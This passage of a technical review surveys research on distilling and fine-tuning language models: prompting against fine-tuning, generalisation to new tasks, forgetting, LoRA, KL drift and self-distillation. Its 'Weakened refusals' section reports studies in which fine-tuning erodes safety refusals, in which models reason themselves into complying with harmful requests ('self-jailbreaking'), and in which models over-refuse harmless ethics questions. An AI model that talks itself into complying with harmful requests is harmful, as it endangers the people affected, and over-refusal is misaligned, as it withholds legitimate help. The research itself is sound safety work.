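These experiments used random examples, and choosing them carefully makes prompting look better. Zhao and colleagues tested 100 candidates and added the best one to a standard prompt, which raised Llama's score on opening questions from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more examples raised it to 7.81, close to the 8.27 that Meta's own assistant version scored. But they chose the examples by how much they improved the score on that same test. On a different test, the share of Llama's answers that an AI judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's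 rose only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

### Why the results differ

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, put both routes on one scale by measuring how much each raises the probability of the right answer, in bits. If a prompt raises that probability from 0.001 to 0.9, the gain is $\log_2 900$, or 9.8 bits. For either route, the average gain is

$$\text{gain} = I + R - L$$

Here $I$ is the information about the answer that the examples leave in the prompt or the weights. $R$ is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, such as what format answers take. Even irrelevant examples can provide this benefit. $L$ is what the model loses by using the information imperfectly.

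When all the examples fit in the prompt, fine-tuning on them can beat prompting by no more than the prompted model's $L$, because the prompt contains all their information. So fine-tuning should do better when the student uses its prompt badly or when there are more examples than the prompt can hold. For GPT-2, a small, old model, Chlon and Huang estimate from fine-tuning's advantage that prompting lost at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token.

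A capable model makes good use of a fact or rule stated clearly in its prompt, whereas fine-tuning may store it in a form that the model can use in only one direction. Prompting therefore generalises further on reversals, syllogisms and Python functions. This probably also explains why retrieved examples helped GPT-4.1-mini so much in agent tasks, although that experiment had no fine-tuned student for comparison. A rule that isn't stated is harder to infer from a prompt, especially for small models and unfamiliar tokens, whereas fine-tuning can use hundreds of examples and go over them many times. When the examples teach a manner of answering, a handful gives the model most of what it can learn from a prompt.

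The effect of model size is less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Flash made better use of its prompt than the 8B version, and in Mosbach's tests prompting matched fine-tuning only at 30 billion parameters. But in Ghosh's tests, Llama 2 7B learned much better from a prompt than the newer Llama 3.1 8B. A weak student is more likely to gain from fine-tuning, but parameter count does not reliably predict whether a particular model will.

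For reasoning, the evidence from teachers' outputs is less direct. Cheng and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's traces helped Qwen2.5 models far more through fine-tuning than in the prompt, but they didn't compare equal sets of examples. In practice the sets are rarely equal, because a prompt can hold only a few long traces and fine-tuning can use far more.

A developer can combine fine-tuning with prompting, but ordinary fine-tuning can make a student worse at learning from its prompt. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation and other tasks. When the prompt contained an example very similar to the question, the fine-tuned translation models did worse than the same models before fine-tuning. Putting random examples in the training prompts didn't help, because they were rarely relevant and the models learned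 to ignore them. When the training examples were always similar to the question, the models relied on their prompts, sometimes copied from them blindly, and did worse when no close example was available. Mixing similar and random examples during training produced models that did well with or without a close example.

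## How do fine-tuned students behave on tasks they were not trained on?

A student can come close to its teacher on the kind of task it trained on and still be far behind on similar tasks. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, small models learned to answer questions about charts. On the dataset that supplied the training questions, one student scored 81.2% and its 32B teacher scored 85.8%. On CharXiv, a set of unfamiliar charts, students trained by an 8B teacher improved from 25.8% to about 28%, while the teacher scored 41.2%. They closed less than a fifth of their gap with the teacher on CharXiv, and about a third on another unfamiliar chart test.

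New tasks can differ from the training data slightly or greatly. A student trained on competition maths may face new problems of the same kind, as DeepSeek's students did on AIME. The task may look the same but have different rules, so the old answers no longer work. Or the student may face a new domain, such as programming after training only on maths.

### Changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle changed rules in a card game and a navigation task. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means training on example answers, whoever wrote them.) In the card game, the model has to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt said so. With a king, an 8, a 4 and a 2, the training rule allows 10 + 8 + 4 + 2. Under the new rule that sum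 is 27, so the model needs something like 13 × 2 − 8 ÷ 4. In the navigation task, the model learned to turn by compass direction and then had to use instructions like "slightly right".

The researchers gave an 11B Llama model some initial supervised training, then trained two copies of it further with equal computation. They trained one copy on more correct answers and the other by reinforcement learning, using feedback from a program that checked its attempts. The table shows the success rate for the card game and the percentage of individual steps that were correct for navigation, both under the changed rules.

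| Task | Starting point | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Changes in appearance had similar effects. Supervised training on black cards lowered the model's success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 13.7%, while reinforcement learning on black cards raised it to 41.2%.

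The harm from supervised training is clear, but the benefit of reinforcement learning in the card game was small. The gain was about 6 points when the model could revise its answer over ten rounds of checking, but half a point with one round. Reinforcement learning also needed an initial supervised stage, without which every run failed because the model didn't give answers in a usable form.

More importantly for distillation, the experiment had no teacher model. The supervised examples contained correct answers without reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a student imitates a model that shows its reasoning.

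### Varied prompts and reasoning traces

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) investigated the cause of these failures using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After training on answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 98% of ordinary Sokoban tests. When the prompt renamed the moves, for example "1" for up and "2" for down, it succeeded on none. But when the researchers gave it the new names and scored its moves by the old ones, it succeeded on 93%, which showed that it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instructions.

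Training did not require the model to use the rules in its prompts. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model that ignores that sentence can reach the same loss as one that uses it. Chu and colleagues had also tried more varied training answers, including mistakes and feedback. When those failed, they concluded that supervised training itself was to blame, but more varied answers don't help if the rule in the prompt never changes.

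Lin and colleagues varied the prompts instead, replacing the names of the moves with random words in each example. The model then succeeded on 84% to 92% of tests with unfamiliar names. In the card game, they varied the value of the face cards. They also trained on reasoning traces from a Qwen3-8B teacher that had been trained on the same game by reinforcement learning. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's success rates in percent.

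| Training | Original rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Some numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 61 | 23 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 78 | 71 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reasoning traces | 95 | 90 | 86 | 80 | 26 |
| Reasoning traces, varied prompts | 96 | 93 | 89 | 84 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93 | 80 | 80 | 69 | 22 |

Chu's changed rule poses two problems. The model has to recognize that the face cards have new values and calculate with numbers above 10, which never appeared in training. Varied prompts solve only the first problem. Reasoning traces largely solve both in this game, probably because a student that writes out its working can try several combinations before it answers. In Sokoban, traces alone were less reliable. With one set of new names for the moves, the student succeeded only 22% of the time until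 the researchers also varied the prompts.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is less convincing. Like Mosbach and colleagues, the researchers picked checkpoints by their scores on the same tests they reported. Their reinforcement learning also worked badly in some cases. For example, a Llama model scored only 43% on ordinary Sokoban after reinforcement learning, compared with 99% after training on traces.

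A fixed training prompt can affect how far a behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 120 fine-tuned models and found that behaviour learned under a prompt close to the model's default persona tended to carry over to more of the other prompts.

### From mathematics to other domains

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether gains in maths carry over to other domains in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They compared more than 20 published models, then ran a controlled test with Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy on correct reasoning traces from the larger Qwen3-32B and another on the same maths problems with reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind and shows two of the individual tests separately.

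| Tests | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| – programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| – planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Nearly all of the student's gain from imitation on the four other reasoning tests came from the planning test. On the other three, its average score rose by less than a point. It improved in science but got worse in programming and medicine. Reinforcement learning raised the same three-test average by more than 9 points.

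Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in maths. The index can mislead when the gain in maths is small or when scores on other tasks start very low. Another student, which learned from the teacher's answers without reasoning traces, gained under 5 points in maths, yet its index for other reasoning was +742, compared with +80 for reinforcement learning. The index was this high because the small gain in maths made the divisor small, and because the student's planning score had risen from a very low starting point, which made its relative gain large.

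The sharp drop in scores on tasks that need little reasoning may also overstate how much ability the student lost. On HaluEval, a model judges whether a text contains false information, so guessing yes or no should give a score of about 50%. The imitation student scored 2.3%, probably because it failed to answer in the form the scoring program expected, not because it lost the ability to judge. When asked to write a resignation email, it filled its reasoning with words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", as if it were solving a maths problem.

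### Longer training and better data

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the imitation experiment with the same base model, the same teacher and about 20,000 maths problems. After one pass through the data, transfer was weak, as Huan and colleagues had found. After eight passes, the student was better than the base model in every domain in the table. Its HaluEval score rose from 54.7% to 72.8%.

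| Training data for Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Teacher's maths traces, one pass | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| Teacher's maths traces, eight passes | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Teacher's maths solutions, no traces | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written maths solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
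| Teacher's traces for a number game | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Repetition itself seems to help. The one-pass run in the table used smaller batches, so it updated the weights as many times as the eight-pass run. With the same number of updates, eight passes through only 2,500 of the problems gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass through all 20,000.

Many scores fell early in training and then recovered. As they fell, the student wrote very long answers and repeatedly pursued unproductive approaches. Later its answers became shorter and more accurate. The student apparently learned a reasoning model's style before its ability to reason, so an experiment that stops early mostly measures the first stage.

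The last row is the best evidence that a student can learn a way of reasoning from one subject and use it in others. The training data came from Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by simple arithmetic, yet the student improved by about 9 points in science and 6 in programming. This fits the earlier finding that the structure of a trace matters more than the accuracy of its numbers. These gains also required a capable student. Countdown traces barely improved the maths scores of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, and a 1.7B Qwen model gained little or nothing even from the maths traces.

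Reasoning habits can also carry over in unwanted ways. After training on maths traces, the students became more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after justifying the requests with phrases like "for educational purposes". Training on the same maths solutions without the traces had a much smaller effect.

A low training loss also doesn't mean that a student will generalise. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that students trained on DeepSeek-R1-0528's traces reached a lower training loss than students trained on gpt-oss-120B's, but did worse on reasoning tests. Removing traces that often branched off in new directions improved the test results.

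### What remains of the claim that supervised training memorises

Comparisons with reinforcement learning also tend to give supervised training less data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on twelve benchmarks from other domains. Reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each problem, raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training did worse with one correct solution per problem, but about as well when they expanded its dataset to about 138,000 solutions, matching the number of attempts in reinforcement learning. Most of the added solutions ended in wrong answers, but they may still have contained useful steps.

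With one solution per problem, the student generalised worse after training on solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B than on solutions from a copy of itself that had been through reinforcement learning. The best large dataset took 90% of its solutions from that copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and the resulting model did better than reinforcement learning. Some of these differences may again reflect answer format, since the student trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, far below what guessing would give on a test where most questions have ten options.

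"SFT memorizes" is therefore wrong as a general rule. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also suggests that poor generalisation may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than from the method. "SFT memorizes" still holds when a model trains on bare answers under one fixed prompt. Reinforcement learning also seems to have a practical advantage, since it generalised in these experiments without such careful choices of prompts, traces and training length. Lin's traces and most of Hou's best dataset came from models trained by reinforcement learning, so neither result shows that supervised training alone could have produced the same generalisation.

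### Inheriting the teacher's strengths and weaknesses

If a student learns how its teacher reasons, it may also generalise as its teacher does. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, using teachers that differed in how narrowly they had specialised. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions and answers that included no reasoning. Training updated all the weights of one copy, which overfitted, but only some layers of another. Each specialist then generated reasoning traces, which they used to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B as its student. They kept only complete traces with correct answers and gave every student the same amount of data.

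| Model | Trained chemistry tasks | Other chemistry tests | Maths, programming and general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| Teacher, all weights changed | 59.7 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| Its student | 40.6 | 46.1 | 25.2 |
| Teacher, some layers changed | 29.6 | 60.2 | 44.0 |
| Its student | 29.5 | 60.5 | 42.1 |

Like its teacher, the overfitted teacher's student improved greatly on the trained tasks and got worse on others, but its losses were even larger. Keeping only correct answers didn't prevent this, because the problem was in the reasoning. The overfitted teacher's complete traces averaged 233 words, compared with about 2,500 for the original model, so the student learned from examples that mostly skipped the working.

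Across chemistry, physics and translation, the rank correlation between teachers' and students' scores was 0.957 over 27 measurements. Some of this correlation arises because every model scores high on the physics tasks and low on the chemistry ones. But the correlation was still unlikely to be due to chance in a stricter test that shuffled the teachers only within each subject (p ≈ 0.009). The pattern also appeared when the teacher was Intern-S1-mini, a science model from a different developer. In the main experiments, the teachers were about the same size as their students and stronger only in their speciality. A much larger teacher would be less likely to have such obvious weaknesses.

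On-policy distillation can pass on a teacher's weaknesses in subjects that the training prompts don't cover. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a student on maths problems with a teacher that was good at maths but worse than the student at science. The student's science score fell below its starting point. When the teacher is better all round, improvements can also spread beyond the training task. Students trained only on English maths problems also improved on Chinese ones, on chains of several problems and in programming, and came close to their teachers' scores.

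These broad gains appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. A stronger teacher from a different base model often produced a weaker student, which improved mostly on the kind of problem in the training data. The researchers suggest that models sharing a base are more compatible, so training can align the student's overall behaviour with the teacher's.

Students are much less likely to inherit texts that a teacher has memorised. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) identified 1,955 examples that a teacher had memorised but an ordinarily trained model of the student's size had not. The student memorised only 18 of them, although it predicted new text better than the ordinary model. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) similarly found that distillation during pretraining improved predictions by up to 8.9% on unfamiliar kinds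 of text, compared with 4.3% on text like the training data.

### Familiar tests can hide differences in size

A small student that matches a larger one on familiar tasks may not match it elsewhere. The clearest numbers come from *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), a study with no teacher model. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. They tested the models on new participants in experiments used for training and on 18 experiments that were not.

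The table shows how much better a model with ten times as many parameters predicted people's choices, measured in nats (the natural-logarithm version of bits). An advantage of 0.1 nats means the larger model assigns about 10% more probability, on average, to the choices people made.

| Models | Familiar experiments, before fine-tuning | Familiar, after | Unseen experiments, before | Unseen, after |
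|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.062 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3 | 0.177 | 0.026 | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning almost removed larger models' advantage on familiar experiments but left most of it on unseen ones. All fourteen fine-tuned models predicted familiar experiments better than Qwen3-14B, the best model without fine-tuning, but only three did so on unseen experiments.

A developer who compared students only on the tasks they trained on could therefore conclude that a small one is good enough, when a larger one would handle new tasks much better. This risk may be lower with students of reasoning models. People's choices are partly random, which limits how well any model can predict them, and even the small models may have nearly reached that limit. Maths problems have definite answers, so larger students have more room to outperform smaller ones on familiar tests, as DeepSeek's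 did on AIME.

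## What does the student lose, and can the loss be avoided?

Training a student on new text can make it worse at things it could already do. A language model stores all its abilities in the same weights, so an update that improves its maths also changes, at least slightly, how it translates or writes emails. The training loss is measured only on the new text, so it doesn't rise when the student gets worse at something else.

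A model with only two weights shows how this happens. Its output is $w_1$ on an old task and $w_1 + w_2$ on a new one. The right outputs are 1 and 3, and the weights start at 1 and 0, so the model gets the old task right and the new one wrong. Training on the new task alone raises both weights equally, because each contributes equally to the error, and stops at 2 and 1. The new output is now right, but the old one has changed from 1 to 2. Weights of 1 and 2 would have solved both tasks, but the loss on the new task is zero either way, so nothing in training favours them. A real model also has many possible solutions to a new task, some of which damage old abilities much more than others, and the training text and method determine which one it reaches.

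In-context examples can't cause this kind of damage, but they can distract the student while they are in the prompt. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) filled Qwen3-8B's prompt with earlier maths problems and its own full solutions to them. Its accuracy on new problems fell from 75.1% to 70.5%. Short notes on the lessons from those solutions raised accuracy to 77.4%.

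Researchers usually measure forgetting by testing a model on unrelated benchmarks before and after training. Some of any drop in score may come from how the model formats its answers, as it probably did when Huan's maths student failed a yes-or-no test. Tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed options largely avoid this problem.

### Smaller updates

One way to limit forgetting is to restrict how training can change the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

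$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \gamma A B$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $A$ is $d \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the update can have, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but with a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together have only 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. They trained Llama 2 7B on programming exercises that GPT-4 had made harder and on maths problems that GPT-3.5 had reworded. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science, using its probabilities to score the answers.

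In programming, full fine-tuning reached 49.7% on HumanEval. After four passes through the data, LoRA reached 35.8% with a rank of 16 and 41.7% with a rank of 64. The model's average on the old abilities was 41.4% after full fine-tuning and 50.9% after LoRA with a rank of 64. With a rank of 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in programming and still forgot less, so learning less does not fully explain why LoRA forgets less.

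The maths results were less favourable to LoRA. With a rank of 256, it forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning (after 16 passes, LoRA scored 56.7% on the old abilities and full fine-tuning scored 55.9%), and full fine-tuning balanced learning and forgetting slightly better. So LoRA's advantage depends on the task, and developers can adjust the rank to choose how much old skill to give up for new skill.

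*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, but can cause more at high learning rates. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA still caused a substantial drop in old abilities. Penalizing departures from the original model reduced that drop by roughly 4 percentage points, but a strong penalty made learning slower or weaker.

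### Distance from the original model

The size of the change to the weights turns out to be a poor guide to forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a much better guide is how far the model's outputs have moved on the new task. They measure this by the KL divergence between the original model's probabilities $q_0$ and the trained model's $q$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

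$$\text{drift} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{y} q_0(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{q_0(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right]$$

This is useful because a developer can calculate it during training without data from the old tasks, which for a language model are too numerous to list.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on three new tasks: maths, chemistry questions and calling software tools. Some copies were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for success, and others by supervised training on the same prompts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the maths solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry answers, so in those two tasks the supervised copies learned from stronger models. They trained dozens of models with different settings and, for each method, kept those with the best trade-offs between learning the new task and retaining old abilities. They measured the old abilities with six benchmarks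 of general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, programming and following instructions.

Scores on those benchmarks hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell with supervised training, most sharply in maths. In chemistry, supervised training gave much the same trade-off between the new skill and benchmark scores in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

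The researchers needed hundreds of training runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they used a very small network. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and, when shown a handwritten digit, to name any even digit if it was even or any odd digit if it was odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct, so the task had many right responses, as maths problems do. The researchers then trained the network further on the digits alone and checked how much it forgot about clothing.

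When the researchers plotted forgetting against the KL divergence, the results for every training method fell on nearly the same curve. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). Measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activity explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%, which is still a strong relationship. The researchers attribute the rest to noise in their estimates.

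Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to test whether staying close to the original model reduces forgetting. They calculated which correct answers would move the network least, then used them as labels for supervised training. This network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore protects against forgetting only by tending to stay close to the original model.

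An invented example shows where that tendency comes from. Suppose a model gives one correct solution a probability of 0.4, another 0.1, and wrong answers 0.5 in total. Reinforcement learning samples from the model's own answers and favours the right ones. If it only removes the wrong answers, the two solutions end up at 0.8 and 0.2. Of all the distributions that are always right, this one is closest to the original by reverse KL, at $\log 2$, or 0.69. If a teacher always writes the second solution and the student learns to do the same, the reverse KL is $\log 10$, or 2.30. Both models always answer correctly, but the reverse KL is more than three times as large for the teacher's student.

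How much a student forgets seems to depend on the source of its training text. A model trained only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, forgot roughly as little as one trained with full reinforcement learning. A method that used both good and bad examples from outside sources caused roughly as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training. A student that learned by supervised imitation from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between gaining new skills and keeping old ones. A student can therefore imitate a teacher without much forgetting if the teacher's text is close to what the student might have written.

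Tu and colleagues found that limiting drift in a teacher also helps its student. They trained their specialist teachers with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. Changing the penalty's strength shifted the specialist's balance between skill in its subject and general ability, and its student's balance shifted the same way.

Nobody has yet explained why a shift on the new task damages old abilities so predictably. Shenfeld and colleagues tested language models of moderate size, so the relationship may differ in the largest ones.

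### Weakened refusals

Assistants also learn to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can easily undo this training by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two assistants on Alpaca and Dolly, collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave them 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded the answers for harm, and the table shows the percentage that received the worst grade.

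| Model | Before, Alpaca prompt | After Alpaca | Before, Dolly prompt | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 31.8 | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The starting figures differ slightly because each dataset came with its own general instructions. An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers and people wrote Dolly's, so the damage doesn't depend on imitating a model. A likely reason for the damage is that every example in such data complies with the request. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm. Mixing 250 examples of refusals into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure from 31.8% to 21.8%, but using 1,000 didn't lower it further.

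Newer models still have this weakness, but the type of data matters. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) repeated the experiment with LoRA on seven chat models, with three random seeds for each. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs and Dolly in 18, both with a median rise of 22 points in harmful compliance. Data for a single task mostly changed compliance by only a few points, except that grade-school maths raised one model's compliance by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended up as much as 26 points apart.

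*RefusalGuard* (2026) found a substantial loss of safety in two other models after LoRA training on the same grade-school maths. A developer therefore can't assume that narrow, harmless data will leave refusals intact, and has to test each finished model. The title of the seven-model study indicates that information about which requests are harmful remains in the models' internal activity even when they comply, so they apparently lose the habit of refusing but can still recognise danger.

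Students trained on reasoning traces can lose even more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a later version of the student that Muennighoff's team had trained on 1,000 traces. They gave it 1,000 harmful questions and had another model classify the answers. They then tried to restore its refusals with 1,000 safety examples, using either the same short reasoning before every refusal or long reasoning written for each question. The reasoning score in the table is the average of the scores on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500.

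| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.8 |
| After training on reasoning traces | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Then refusals with short, fixed reasoning | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| Then refusals with long reasoning | 30.8 | 56.3 |

The short refusals made the model very safe but erased all its gains in reasoning. Five passes through such data also teach the model to stop reasoning after a sentence or two. The long refusals reduced accuracy much less, but the model trained on them gave nearly twice as many harmful answers as the original model.

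The harmful questions include very mild ones, such as a request for a Spanish swear word, so 60.4% doesn't mean that the student helps with most dangerous requests. Huang and colleagues also report 50.7% for DeepSeek's 32B Qwen student and compare it with the same assistant model. But DeepSeek started from the base version, which hadn't been through the assistant's training, so that student may never have had the refusals it supposedly lost. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, had safety training that used reinforcement learning with 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, but no such stage is documented for DeepSeek's students.

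*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in a broader comparison of reasoning models with the assistants they came from. Distilled models resisted 20% of a set of adversarial harmful requests, while the assistants resisted 80%. Larger KL shifts on sensitive prompts often went with larger losses, much as in the experiments on forgetting. But models trained on reasoning traces also refused 83% of a set of harmless questions about ethics, while the original assistants refused less than 1%. So training made the models worse at judging when to refuse, not simply more willing to comply.

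A student may be able to regain its refusals without losing much reasoning ability. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models trained on harmless reasoning data comply with harmful requests after reasoning that the requests are less harmful than they look. A small amount of training on reasoning about safety largely fixed this and preserved the models' reasoning ability. The loss of reasoning ability that Huang and colleagues measured may therefore come more from their safety data and training settings than from an unavoidable conflict between safety and reasoning.

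### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a student to behave without a given prompt as a model behaves with it. The method aims to protect old abilities, as prompting does, and to cost less per call, as fine-tuning does.

The method goes back to Askell and colleagues' *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and Snell, Klein and Zhong's *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). As Ye and colleagues describe this earlier approach, the teacher writes answers with extra context in its prompt. This context was typically a fixed set of examples or guidelines. The student sees only the question and trains on the teacher's text, matching the teacher's probabilities by minimizing forward KL divergence.

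This has the usual weakness of supervised imitation, since the student never practises on its own text. Two methods from early 2026 replace the teacher's text with the student's. With $c$ for the context, $p$ for the teacher's probability and $q$ for the student's, the quantity to minimise over the student's answer $y$ is

$$L_{\text{context}} = \sum_{t}\sum_{v} q(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \log \frac{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(v \mid c, x, y_{<t})}$$

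This is the reverse KL of ordinary on-policy distillation, except that only the teacher is given the context $c$. The context alone gives the teacher an advantage, so the teacher and student can be the same model.

### A model as its own teacher

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call their version self-distillation fine-tuning. It needs a set of questions, each with a demonstration of a good answer, which can come from a stronger model. Training repeats these steps:

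1. The student sees a question alone and writes an answer.
2. The teacher's prompt contains the question, the demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own words, including its reasoning. As in ordinary on-policy distillation, it gives its probabilities at every position in the student's answer.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student called the wrong software tool, for example, the teacher will have given that tool's name a low probability, because the demonstration shows the right one.
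4. The teacher's weights move a small step, between 1% and 5%, towards the student's new weights.

The last step matters because the teacher has to improve along with the student without copying the student's random fluctuations. A teacher with the original, frozen weights gave worse results, and one that always had the student's latest weights made training unstable. Forward KL worked best in practice, although the researchers' theory favours reverse KL.

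The method depends on the demonstration improving the model without making it behave like a different model. On questions about software tools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 42% right unaided and 100% right with the demonstration in its prompt. Each demonstration answers the question being asked, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The distance from the original model is more informative. A demonstration in the prompt moved the model's probabilities 0.68 nats from its usual ones, while supervised training on the same demonstrations moved them 1.26 nats.

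The table compares the methods on three new skills. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry demonstrations. "Old" is the average score on six general benchmarks like those in the earlier study of forgetting. "Repair" is a second stage of on-policy distillation, with the original model as teacher, meant to restore lost abilities.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Chemistry: new | Old | Tools: new | Old | Medicine: new | Old |
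|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Supervised | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| Supervised, then repair | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught each skill better than supervised training and lowered the average score on old abilities by at most a point. The score for following instructions fell further after the chemistry training, from 74.3% to 66.8% with self-distillation and to 35.3% with supervised training. This second drop accounts for more than half of the fall in supervised training's average. The researchers chose the settings for every method by performance on the new skill, so gentler supervised training might have caused less forgetting, though it would probably have taught less chemistry.

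When one model learned the three skills in turn, supervised training on each new skill weakened the earlier ones, while self-distillation largely preserved them. Self-distillation also did better than supervised training on the teacher's answers, so the benefit comes partly from training on text the student generates, not just from using a teacher that stays close to the student.

Self-distillation can also teach a model new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues wrote questions about articles on natural disasters in 2025, which the model's pretraining data didn't cover. After supervised training on the answers, the model got 80% of new questions about the articles fully right, compared with 89% after self-distillation. The difference was larger on indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, where supervised training scored 80% and self-distillation 98%. This fits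 Lampinen's finding that models draw inferences more easily from facts in their prompt than from facts in their weights. The teacher has the article in its prompt and can make the connections while the student learns. The teacher also needed a worked answer in its prompt. When it had only the article, the student scored 75%.

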